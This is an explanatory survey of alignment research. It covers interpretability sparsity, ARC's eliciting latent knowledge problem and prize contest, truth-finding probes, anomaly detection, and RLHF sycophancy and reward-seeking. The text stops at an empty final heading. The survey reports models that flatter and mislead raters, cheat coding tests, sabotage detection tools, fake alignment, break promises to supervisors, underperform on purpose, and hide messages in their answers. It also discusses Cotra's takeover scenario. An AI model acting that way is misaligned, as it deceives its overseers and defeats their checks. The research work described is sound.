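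*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep per token to stop its loss rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had an accurate label, nobody could read an explanation with 286,000 parts for a single token. A particular behaviour may need far fewer, as the circuits of Arora and colleagues suggest, but someone would have to find the right ones each time. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain whole models by their parts, but over the year to December 2026 it shifted towards work with nearer safety uses, as Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

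inneratom-ai also noticed that Goodfire had left one always-active expert untouched. When the group included it, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. A better way of choosing neurons brought this down to 12% for the same loss, so the model is still sparse, but less so than the headline figure implies.

Each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it, so its neurons may also look selective because those tokens were already alike. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not repeated this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

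testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire had used and proposed harder ones, including gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This is the 2021 warning about datasets again, and it matters most for safety, where people want to predict what a model will do in situations unlike the familiar ones. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. OpenAI held talks about buying the company or working with it, according to The Information, in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

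The field had treated the claim that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures as settled. The November results have weakened that claim but have not yet rebutted it. At the end of November, inneratom-ai was preparing a labelling study to check the 90% figure independently.

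## Eliciting latent knowledge, a problem posed by inviting objections

ELK would have a network report what it knows in answer to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, whereas researchers who study neurons try to work out for themselves what the network is computing. ARC also treated objections differently from the proposers of amplification and debate. When Christiano and colleagues published the problem in December 2021, they described, for each of a series of possible solutions, a case in which it would fail. They then offered money to anyone who could do better.

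### Why correct labels are not enough

The AI system in the vault example first works out what will happen and then uses that to predict the camera footage. The reporter is an extra part of the network that shares the first stage and answers questions about it. The obvious approach is to train it on cases that people find easy. Developers could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is easy to spot, and reward the reporter for giving the same answers as people. They would hope that it stays honest when a stronger AI takes over. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, since translating what the network already knows may be the most natural way to answer.

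To show how it could go wrong, they imagined that the AI and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of uncertain facts with arrows showing which facts depend on which. The people's diagram has one entry for the diamond's location, which might be "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The AI's diagram has an entry for what is at each point in space. An honest reporter, which the report calls the direct translator, searches those points for the diamond and converts its position into the people's terms. The other reporter, the human simulator, takes only the plan and the footage from the AI's diagram and works out what a person watching would conclude.

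Any mistake in people's labels favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. Developers could try to counter this by penalising complicated reporters, but this may also favour the simulator. The simulator's complexity depends only on how people model the world, while the translator's has to grow with the AI's own model, which could be far larger.

ARC restricted the problem to clear failures. A reporter fails if the question is about something concrete, the model understands the words, and it gives a wrong answer while correctly predicting the effects of the event it denies. A solution also has to add only a little to the computing power needed to train and run the original system.

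### Builder and breaker

ARC's research method is a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker then describes a possible world, including how the AI and the people in it reason, and a bad reporter that this training might produce there. The breaker does not have to show that the world is likely. The builder can argue that the world is inconsistent, or that training would produce the honest reporter. If neither argument works, the builder needs a new proposal.

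In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people watching, and then labels the result. Suppose a person could think of 100 software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer would give the wrong answer and lose points, so the training seems to favour honesty. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates an extremely thorough observer who checks all 100. This reporter does as well as the honest one in training, but fails once a stronger AI uses a flaw outside those 100, such as a little-known property of transistors that can corrupt the camera's memory.

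The builder can respond by giving people AI assistants to teach them the missing science. Debate and amplification are two ways of training such assistants, and Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that both work. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains neural networks, may acquire some knowledge with far fewer resources than any process that people can follow. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources to train than a system that can explain why each protein folds as it does. Given similar resources, the AI guarding the vault could therefore know things that people and their assistants do not.

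Another proposal uses the order in which the AI works things out. A robber might steal the diamond and leave a false picture in front of the camera, and the picture might later tear. Once the AI has worked out the theft, the honest reporter can say that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator has to wait until the AI has also worked out whether anyone will see the tear. Developers could therefore penalise reporters for needing more of the AI's calculation before they answer.

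The breaker changes the robber's plan so that the robber hacks the camera first and then takes the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is hacked, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the robber will steal it. A reporter that answers "safe" at this point finishes sooner than an honest one, so the penalty favours the wrong reporter.

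None of the report's proposals withstood the objections, but Christiano and colleagues thought the later ones made it harder for a bad reporter to succeed. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of enough progress within a year to change the outlook for the whole problem.

### The prizes

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited the public to play the builder in early 2022. It listed nine features the breaker had used so far, and an entry had to work in a world with all nine or show that some were impossible. An entry that forced the breaker to invent something new would win at least $5,000. The top prize of $50,000 was for an idea ARC had not considered that either looked promising enough or could be broken only with a new idea. None of the prizes required a complete solution.

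The first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, $70,000 went to eight people, although the list names only seven, one of them twice. Holden Karnofsky would also have won $15,000 had he not sat on ARC's board. ARC received 197 proposals in all. Its *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The largest prize was $20,000, so nobody won the $50,000. ARC did not plan to judge later entries, though it said it might consider a promising one for a prize.

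One popular idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the first AI's internal state. Honest answers should help, while a human simulator only repeats what people could infer from the footage. But a reporter can hide messages in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check. Some entrants limited the reporter's choice of words and required its answers to be consistent with each other. The breaker then needed a world in which many different consistent stories match the footage, so that the choice of story can carry a message. Suspected tampering provides such cases, because the footage leaves open so much of what happened.

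Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed penalising reporters whose answers change sharply when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a robber makes ten attempts to raise a false picture in front of the camera, taking one second on the first and half as long on each one after, until on the tenth the picture goes up between two frames. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that all is well. The honest reporter gives nearly the same answer on the ninth and tenth attempts. ARC's counterexample was an AI that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so the honest reporter's answers would change sharply too.

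Others suggested training a series of slightly stronger AIs, each with a reporter only slightly different from the last. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest because each update is small. The breaker imagines an AI that develops a completely new way of making predictions and at first gives it very little weight. An honest reporter would immediately need a whole new translation. A reporter that simulated people for the new part and translated the rest would be simpler.

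Most of the counterexamples depend on the assumption that simulating a person is much easier than translating the AI's knowledge. No entry found a way round this assumption that ARC could not break, so ARC awarded prizes according to how much more the breaker had to assume. ARC thought spare wording was almost always available, so entries that failed for that reason received only honourable mentions. Prizes went to entries that failed only in a more contrived world, which made the objection harder to sustain but did not answer it. ARC had already considered most of the approaches and was surprised by how many entrants converged on them.

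### Whether the worst case is a fair test

A builder's method has to work in every world the breaker can describe, so one counterexample is enough to defeat it. Almost any method may fail under those rules, including methods that would work on every network anyone will ever train. Real networks do not reason with a single tidy Bayes net, and the contest gives little evidence of how often the rejected training methods would go wrong in practice.

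Christiano and colleagues anticipated this objection. They worried that a method suited to human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. They also thought the worst case might be easier to study, because researchers can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. They did not expect a messier Bayes net to make honest reporting easier, and thought it would be odd for a method to work on a messy network but fail on a simple one.

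These are good reasons to look for a worst-case solution, but a counterexample does not predict that a method will fail in practice. ARC acknowledged in the report that the simplest training might work even for very capable AIs, and it expected the best practical attempt at ELK to use many of the ideas it had rejected. The counterexamples therefore ruled out those ideas only as guaranteed solutions. In its contest rules, ARC said that better data alone would probably not be enough and that an entry should look inside the model. The 2026 theorem of Friedl and colleagues, which covers training based only on behaviour, supports ARC's caution on this point.

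### Looking for truth in a model's activations

Other researchers took up ELK as an experimental problem. A language model's output does not reliably show what it knows, because training rewards likely text. *Article review discovering latent knowledge Burns Ye et al* gives the example of an AI that outputs a statement, in Danish, that it does not speak any Danish. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues instead looked for truth in a model's activations, without using labels for which answers were right.

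Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one that answers yes (x⁺) and one that answers no (x⁻). The researchers record the model's activations for both and remove the average difference between the yes and no statements, so that the word itself gives nothing away. They then train a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the activations and gives each statement a probability p of being true. Training minimises the average of

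[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is small when the probe gives one of them a probability near 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.01, while 0.5 for both gives 0 + 0.25 and 0.9 for both gives 0.64 + 0.81. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when prompts led a model to give wrong answers.

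Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) objected in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that properties other than truth also have this structure. For any yes-or-no property of a question, let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if it does not. A probe that sets p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a loss of zero. The loss therefore cannot single out knowledge, and the probe will tend to find whichever suitable property stands out most in the activations.

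They showed this by adding either "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews. The probe learned to tell the two words apart instead of telling good reviews from bad ones. In another test, the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probe could end up tracking her opinion. A probe that does this is close to the human simulator, whose answers are as consistent as the honest reporter's.

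ARC had made a similar point before the method existed. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters for inconsistent answers. They suspected that some dishonest strategy would always pass, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, but they called this argument far from watertight. Farquhar and colleagues gave a proof for one formula and showed the failure in real models. Varma had also been one of the winners in ARC's contest.

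EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, built its own ELK project on contrast-consistent search. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers used 12 sets of questions to train models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes could usually recover the right answer from the middle layers even when the model gave the wrong one. The best probe compared paired statements, like contrast-consistent search, but used logistic regression, which learns from labelled answers. It closed 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts on a standard measure of how well a probe separates true statements from false ones.

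This repaired the method but gave up its main appeal, which was that it needed no labels. The result is encouraging for the simple approach of training on easy cases, because these models held the right answer in a form that a simple probe could read. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew the correct answers. The same is true of Shone and Dunlap's 2026 tests on models trained to forget hacking knowledge. A human simulator would also do well on questions whose answers people know, so tests like these cannot rule it out. Newer tools that translate a model's activity into text have the same limitation, because someone still has to check the translation.

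### Asking whether the footage looks good for the usual reason

ARC itself stopped trying to train a reporter directly. It next proposed explaining why the AI predicts footage of a safe diamond in ordinary cases, then checking whether the same explanation holds for each new plan. If the AI predicts that footage for a different reason, such as a hacked camera, the system raises an alarm. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It avoids translating the AI's concepts into human ones, because a computer only has to check whether the explanation still applies, and nobody needs to understand it.

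The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the work into three parts: defining what counts as an explanation, finding explanations for important behaviour, and checking whether a given case happened because of a given explanation. ARC had some intuition for why the first and last should be possible, but none for finding explanations, which it named as the main technical risk.

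The explanations were to be heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating things as independent unless there is a known connection between them. Mathematicians use them to predict the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n. If n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)², which gives about 6,250 pairs below one million. But if n is odd, so is n + 2, and there are similar links for 3, 5 and other small primes. Allowing for these raises the estimate to about 8,250, and the true number is 8,169. The argument is not a proof, but it explains why there are roughly that many pairs, and it can be corrected whenever someone notices another connection. ARC wanted a formal language for arguments like this that would also work for neural networks.

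### A former researcher's objections

David Matolcsi worked on this plan at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer thought it would succeed. He then published three posts on its obstacles, beginning with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025). By his account, ARC's staff usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, while his own estimate was about zero.

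Matolcsi worried most about which facts an explanation can leave unexplained. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data, and there is no deeper reason inside the model. An explanation has to accept some facts like this. But "the model behaves well whenever we test it" could also pass as a fact learned from data, and accepting it would let a deceptive model go undetected. He knew of no rule for accepting the first fact while requiring an explanation for the second.

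Asking for too much explanation also causes trouble. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A search rewarded for deeper explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything to do with deception. ARC answered that an explanation has to capture only as much as the model has learned, but Matolcsi never understood how to make that precise.

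He also pointed out that people often explain events by someone's goals, for example by saying that there is food in the shop because competent staff want to stock the shelves. "The footage shows a diamond because a competent AI wants it to" is the same kind of explanation, and it is true whether the AI protects the diamond or hacks the camera. Such an explanation would miss the difference that ARC wanted to detect.

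Some of his doubts concerned the underlying mathematics. ARC believed that every surprising mathematical truth has an explanation not much longer than its statement. The Hadamard conjecture, about square grids of 1s and −1s, is short and widely believed, but ARC's researchers had found no simple reason for it to be true. *David Matolcsi's Shortform* presents the difficulties as a conversation with an outsider, who asks what happens if the AI builds a robot to tamper with the cameras and what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour. Matolcsi could not answer, and wrote that outsiders usually reached such questions within minutes.

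In a related complaint, a reader of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, an overview of the programme, thought heuristic arguments were useful but saw no results to justify making the whole plan depend on them. The reader compared this reliance to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from ideas about simple computer programs.

ARC supported Matolcsi in writing the posts and announced the series on its own website. One of its researchers replied under the first post that the best case for the work was a more modest goal than the complete plan, namely a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply to neural networks. Matolcsi answered that even this would require deciding which facts learned from data need no explanation. After thinking it over and talking to others, the researcher agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the question, and said it seemed worth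 working on both problems in parallel to some extent. ARC accepted the difficulty and continued with the programme.

### ARC's programme in 2026

By then ARC had already begun to give the work a more measurable target. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) set the goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. Random testing is a poor way to find rare disasters. If one input in a million leads to catastrophe, 100,000 random tests have less than a 10% chance of finding such an input. ARC conjectures that a method using the network's structure can always estimate quantities such as the chance of catastrophe at least as well as random testing can for the same effort. It calls this the matching sampling principle. Jacob Hilton of ARC reported in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that methods of this kind had beaten simple random testing at estimating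 the chance of rare outputs.

This goal has the advantage that a failure would be visible, whereas nobody could say exactly when an explanation was good enough. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* described a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The plan needs a mathematically defined function that scores the model's outputs, though this function may be far too slow for everyday use. ARC now lists anomaly detection as optional. Without it, the plan depends more on the scoring function, because a function that used only camera footage would still rate a fake diamond as acceptable.

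ARC is still pursuing its larger goal. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director planned to spend six months advancing the core programme, which aims to use explanations of a network's behaviour to detect and correct misalignment. In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's post, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that it now had much clearer answers to some of Matolcsi's questions. The commenter also described explaining purely computational systems as a clean subproblem, because a failure there could not be due to facts learned from data.

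ARC has again invited outsiders to improve on its work, launching a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to find better ways of estimating the outputs of random networks. Entrants are scored on a number that anyone can check, rather than judged by a breaker. But networks with random weights have learned nothing about Barack Obama or anyone else, so even a clear success on them would not test Matolcsi's main objection.

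## The objection that RLHF teaches models to please the grader

ELK began with the worry that a system trained on people's judgements might learn to tell them whatever they would believe. RLHF, which is in everyday use, also trains systems on people's judgements. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) lists it as one of three standard ways to turn a network that predicts text into a useful assistant. Critics object that a model rewarded for good ratings will learn to get them, even by misleading its raters.

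### Mistakes that training can exploit

Suppose the score a rater gives an answer is its real quality plus the rater's error. Random errors mostly cancel out over many ratings, but training can exploit errors that follow a pattern. For example, a user asks for comments on a business plan with a serious flaw. An answer that points out the flaw deserves 7 points and one that praises the plan deserves 5, but raters enjoy praise and give it 3 extra points, so the flattering answer scores 8 and the honest one 7. Under the formula that RLHF's reward model uses, a rater comparing the two would still choose the honest answer about 27% of the time, but a model that maximises the score will always give the flattering one.

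Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. More training against the same reward model makes it worse, because beyond some point the reward score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls.

A more capable model that understands its work is graded, whether by a person, a reward model or a program that runs tests, could work out what the grader rewards and aim for that. This is called reward-seeking. Such a model behaves just like one that aims to help when the grader judges well, and scores higher when the grader judges badly, so training never favours the model that aims to help. Reward hacking is narrower, and means getting a high score by a trick the developers did not intend, such as editing the tests that a program has to pass. A model can learn one such trick without aiming for reward in general.

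### Cotra's scenario, 2022

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, who had helped write the ELK report, followed the objection to its most extreme conclusion. She imagined a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex on a wide variety of tasks, using human feedback and other measures of performance as the reward. Alex becomes a good planner and learns how its training works. It can earn a lot of reward honestly, but because people make systematic mistakes, it earns more by also telling them what they want to hear and making its work look better than it is. Cotra called this "playing the training game".

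The damage stays small while Magma's staff can follow what Alex does. Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on scientific research, and soon people can judge only whether things seem to be going well. The copies can then get more reward by falsifying records, threatening people or taking control of the reward. Taking control would also help Alex if it wanted something other than reward. If Magma caught an early attempt and penalised it, Alex might only learn to wait for a better chance.

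Cotra concluded that an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced to build the most powerful models possible, if this kind of training kept working as models grew, and if companies took only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. She assumed this carelessness to see what would follow from it, and did not predict it. She also pointed out that ordinary safety training could fix the faults that stop a company from selling a model, such as prejudiced remarks, without reducing the risk of a takeover. Commercial pressure might therefore never lead to a deeper fix.

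Some machine-learning researchers doubted that such training could produce a model as capable as Alex. That doubt is harder to defend now. According to Lambert, large training runs cover about a million environments, and developers overall use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for the initial training on text.

### Christiano's defence, 2023

By early 2023, ChatGPT had made RLHF famous, and some safety researchers thought that inventing it had been a mistake. Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, answered them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had always expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and because a model might behave well until nobody could stop it. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that learning from expensive human judgements was impractical, and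 they took no interest in how it might fail later. He built RLHF partly to get them interested, and partly because debate and similar methods reuse its parts, which somebody had to get working. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a summary of a 2023 survey of the method's faults, quotes his description of it as a "basic solution".

One criticism was that RLHF hides problems by removing behaviour that looks bad and leaving behaviour that is bad but looks fine. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with a deliberately weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. He also thought critics were too optimistic in expecting people without RLHF to look for deep solutions. He expected such people to use cruder patches.

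Others thought a first step toward this approach was worthless because the whole approach could not work. Christiano agreed that this would be a powerful argument if true, but he replied that most of the expected difficulties would arise only after AI passed human level, and nobody knew how long after. He wrote that existing arguments made it plausible that models would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures, but could not show that this was 90% likely rather than 50%.

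Most of the discussion underneath was about whether RLHF had sped up AI. Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, thought RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and the much less successful GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because of its chat format and because the public hadn't known how good language models had become. When they compared figures, they disagreed less than it had seemed. Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought 8 to 16 weeks.

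A few weeks later Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that insulted and threatened users. Microsoft had apparently trained it with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good examples, but not with RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that only RLHF could have made ChatGPT fit to sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

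In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, another critic argued that the work was pointless if others would have done it anyway and harmful if they would not. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that people have to weigh a harmful side effect against the benefits. He found it a more compelling argument against his work, and the most compelling one overall, that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100.

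Christiano defended RLHF research as having been worth doing, but he did not dispute that RLHF rewards pleasing the grader. When a commenter argued that RLHF spoils a useful property of models that only predict text, he called most of the reasoning magical thinking but accepted one version of the concern. He wrote that models trained with RLHF "will likely try to produce outputs humans rate highly", even by means that harm the raters.

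### Flattery and false confidence

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user asked Claude 1.3 whether it was sure of a correct answer, it wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer.

They then looked for the cause in the training data. When people compared pairs of answers, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer they chose. A reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a well-written answer that endorsed a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation did better, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher nearly half the time. This is close to direct evidence for the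 objection. However, some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so RLHF is not its only source.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied an effect that is harder to spot than flattery. They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions or its solutions to programming problems, then compared the verdicts with the known answers. RLHF made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. After the training, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. More time might have helped, but paid raters are often in a hurry too. Christiano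 had suggested this sort of experiment in 2023, with a weak overseer whose mistakes researchers can check.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good. Users in a trial also liked the model, but this was no reassurance because people tend to like being flattered.

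### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Models that write software often learn from an automatic grader that runs tests on their programs. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, asked what else a model learns when it cheats such a grader. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, such as making a program exit with a success code before any test can fail. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that were known to be vulnerable to these methods.

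At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time. When asked a simple question about its goals, half the time it reasoned privately about how to appear aligned. Ordinary RLHF with chat-style questions made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent with access to tools.

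That last result is a case of RLHF covering up a problem, which is the charge Christiano had dismissed. The researchers could still find the problem because they tested the model on other kinds of task. The experiment does not show how often models learn to cheat on their own, because the documents had described the tricks in advance.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model may game its tests out of habit, or behave well because it expects a reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to test whether a model is seeking reward. They changed what the model believed about its grader and measured how far its behaviour changed to match.

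The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, training manuals and screencast scripts, that treated the new belief about what the grader wants as an established fact. Stating this in a prompt would not work well, because a capable model may suspect a test and do whatever it thinks the testers would like. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model could not just copy the behaviour.

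Changing only the belief about the grader caused another problem. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code, it may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The documents therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) and users prefer loops, while a second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs in which a copy uses comprehensions, the measure is

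Δ = logit R(grader likes them, users don't) − logit R(users like them, grader doesn't)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The logit keeps the measure useful for habits that are already very common or very rare.

The researchers tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each trained to please either the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, it ranked the grader slightly above the user even for the version trained to please users. The researchers attributed this to that version's weak training and the original model's existing preference for the grader.

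They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one long reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each version to cover three matters of coding style, both directions of preference, and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and invented European Union regulations. The regulations were a control, expected to have little influence. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whichever authority it was paired with. Preferences between the other three authorities changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to anything in the documents. The rise was clear on short programming tasks and on a task about promises, but weaker and less certain on two other sets that the team examined closely.

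The choice between single and double quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers ran the same test on honesty. In some documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In others, these preferences were swapped. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found it could not finish the task without it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Between the two versions, the gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2 on the logit scale. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

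The 87% was also close to the rate at which the late version broke the promise before reading any of the documents. Telling it that the grader wanted results at any cost changed little, which suggests it had already been acting as if that were so. Its written reasoning sometimes makes the choice explicit. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as a striking case, the model writes that leadership treats broken promises as failures and that the grader runs tests, then decides to make the promise and break it.

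Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had trained to cheat on programming tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned, so learning to cheat seems to have produced a broader tendency to please the grader, at least in gpt-oss-120b.

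The o3 evidence comes from a single run, mostly short tasks, and a grader that was a program rather than a person. The versions tested were also not the product OpenAI released. The researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. In the LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader asked whether the method works only because no model has yet learned to distrust such documents. The researchers had raised the same doubt about future models.

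Newer systems show signs of the same tendency without any planted beliefs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of a Claude Mythos model that gained access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score would have looked suspicious. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

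### Why varied training may make it worse

When a model learns the wrong lesson from training, developers usually add more varied examples, so that following the wrong lesson no longer earns reward. A model that has learned to seek reward passes the new examples too, because it does whatever earns reward on each one.

More varied training might even encourage reward-seeking. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, studied which traits spread during training. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several training pipelines. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including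 reward-seeking.

Suppose, for example, that a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. If all of them take place in one environment, a trick that works only there has 10,000 chances to be reinforced. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each local trick has only ten chances, while the habit of asking what the grader wants can be reinforced in all 10,000 attempts. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reached a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model. With enough variety in that model, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, and each further tenfold drop in its starting probability requires roughly the same proportional increase in variety.

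A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic carries over from one environment to another, just as reward-seeking does. Varied training should therefore also strengthen the general skills that developers want, so developers are unlikely to give up such training. They use a million environments in a large run, and have thus moved a long way in the direction that the framework predicts is risky.

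### Countermeasures and their measured effects

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and treat behaviour problems as a reason to delay it. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three measures that reduced the spread of misconduct: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which an instruction during training tells the model that cheating is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%. This is probably because a model learns to act like a bad actor in general when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it has permission. Anthropic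 has used the technique in training Claude. Højmark and colleagues regard it as a partial remedy and cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which misbehaviour could remain hidden until something in the context triggered it.

OpenAI and Apollo Research also trained o3 to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues reported in 2025 that covert misbehaviour in a wide range of tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model recognised more often that it was being tested, which accounted for part of the improvement. Højmark and colleagues reported that the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

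Debate training gives the model an opponent as well as a judge. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, it reduced gaming of the judge, though the critics also learned some tricks. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* accepts that flawed training will create some unintended motive and proposes choosing which one. Developers would try to make cheating lead to a contained, harmless kind of reward-seeking instead of a desire for long-term power.

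### A warning and some hope

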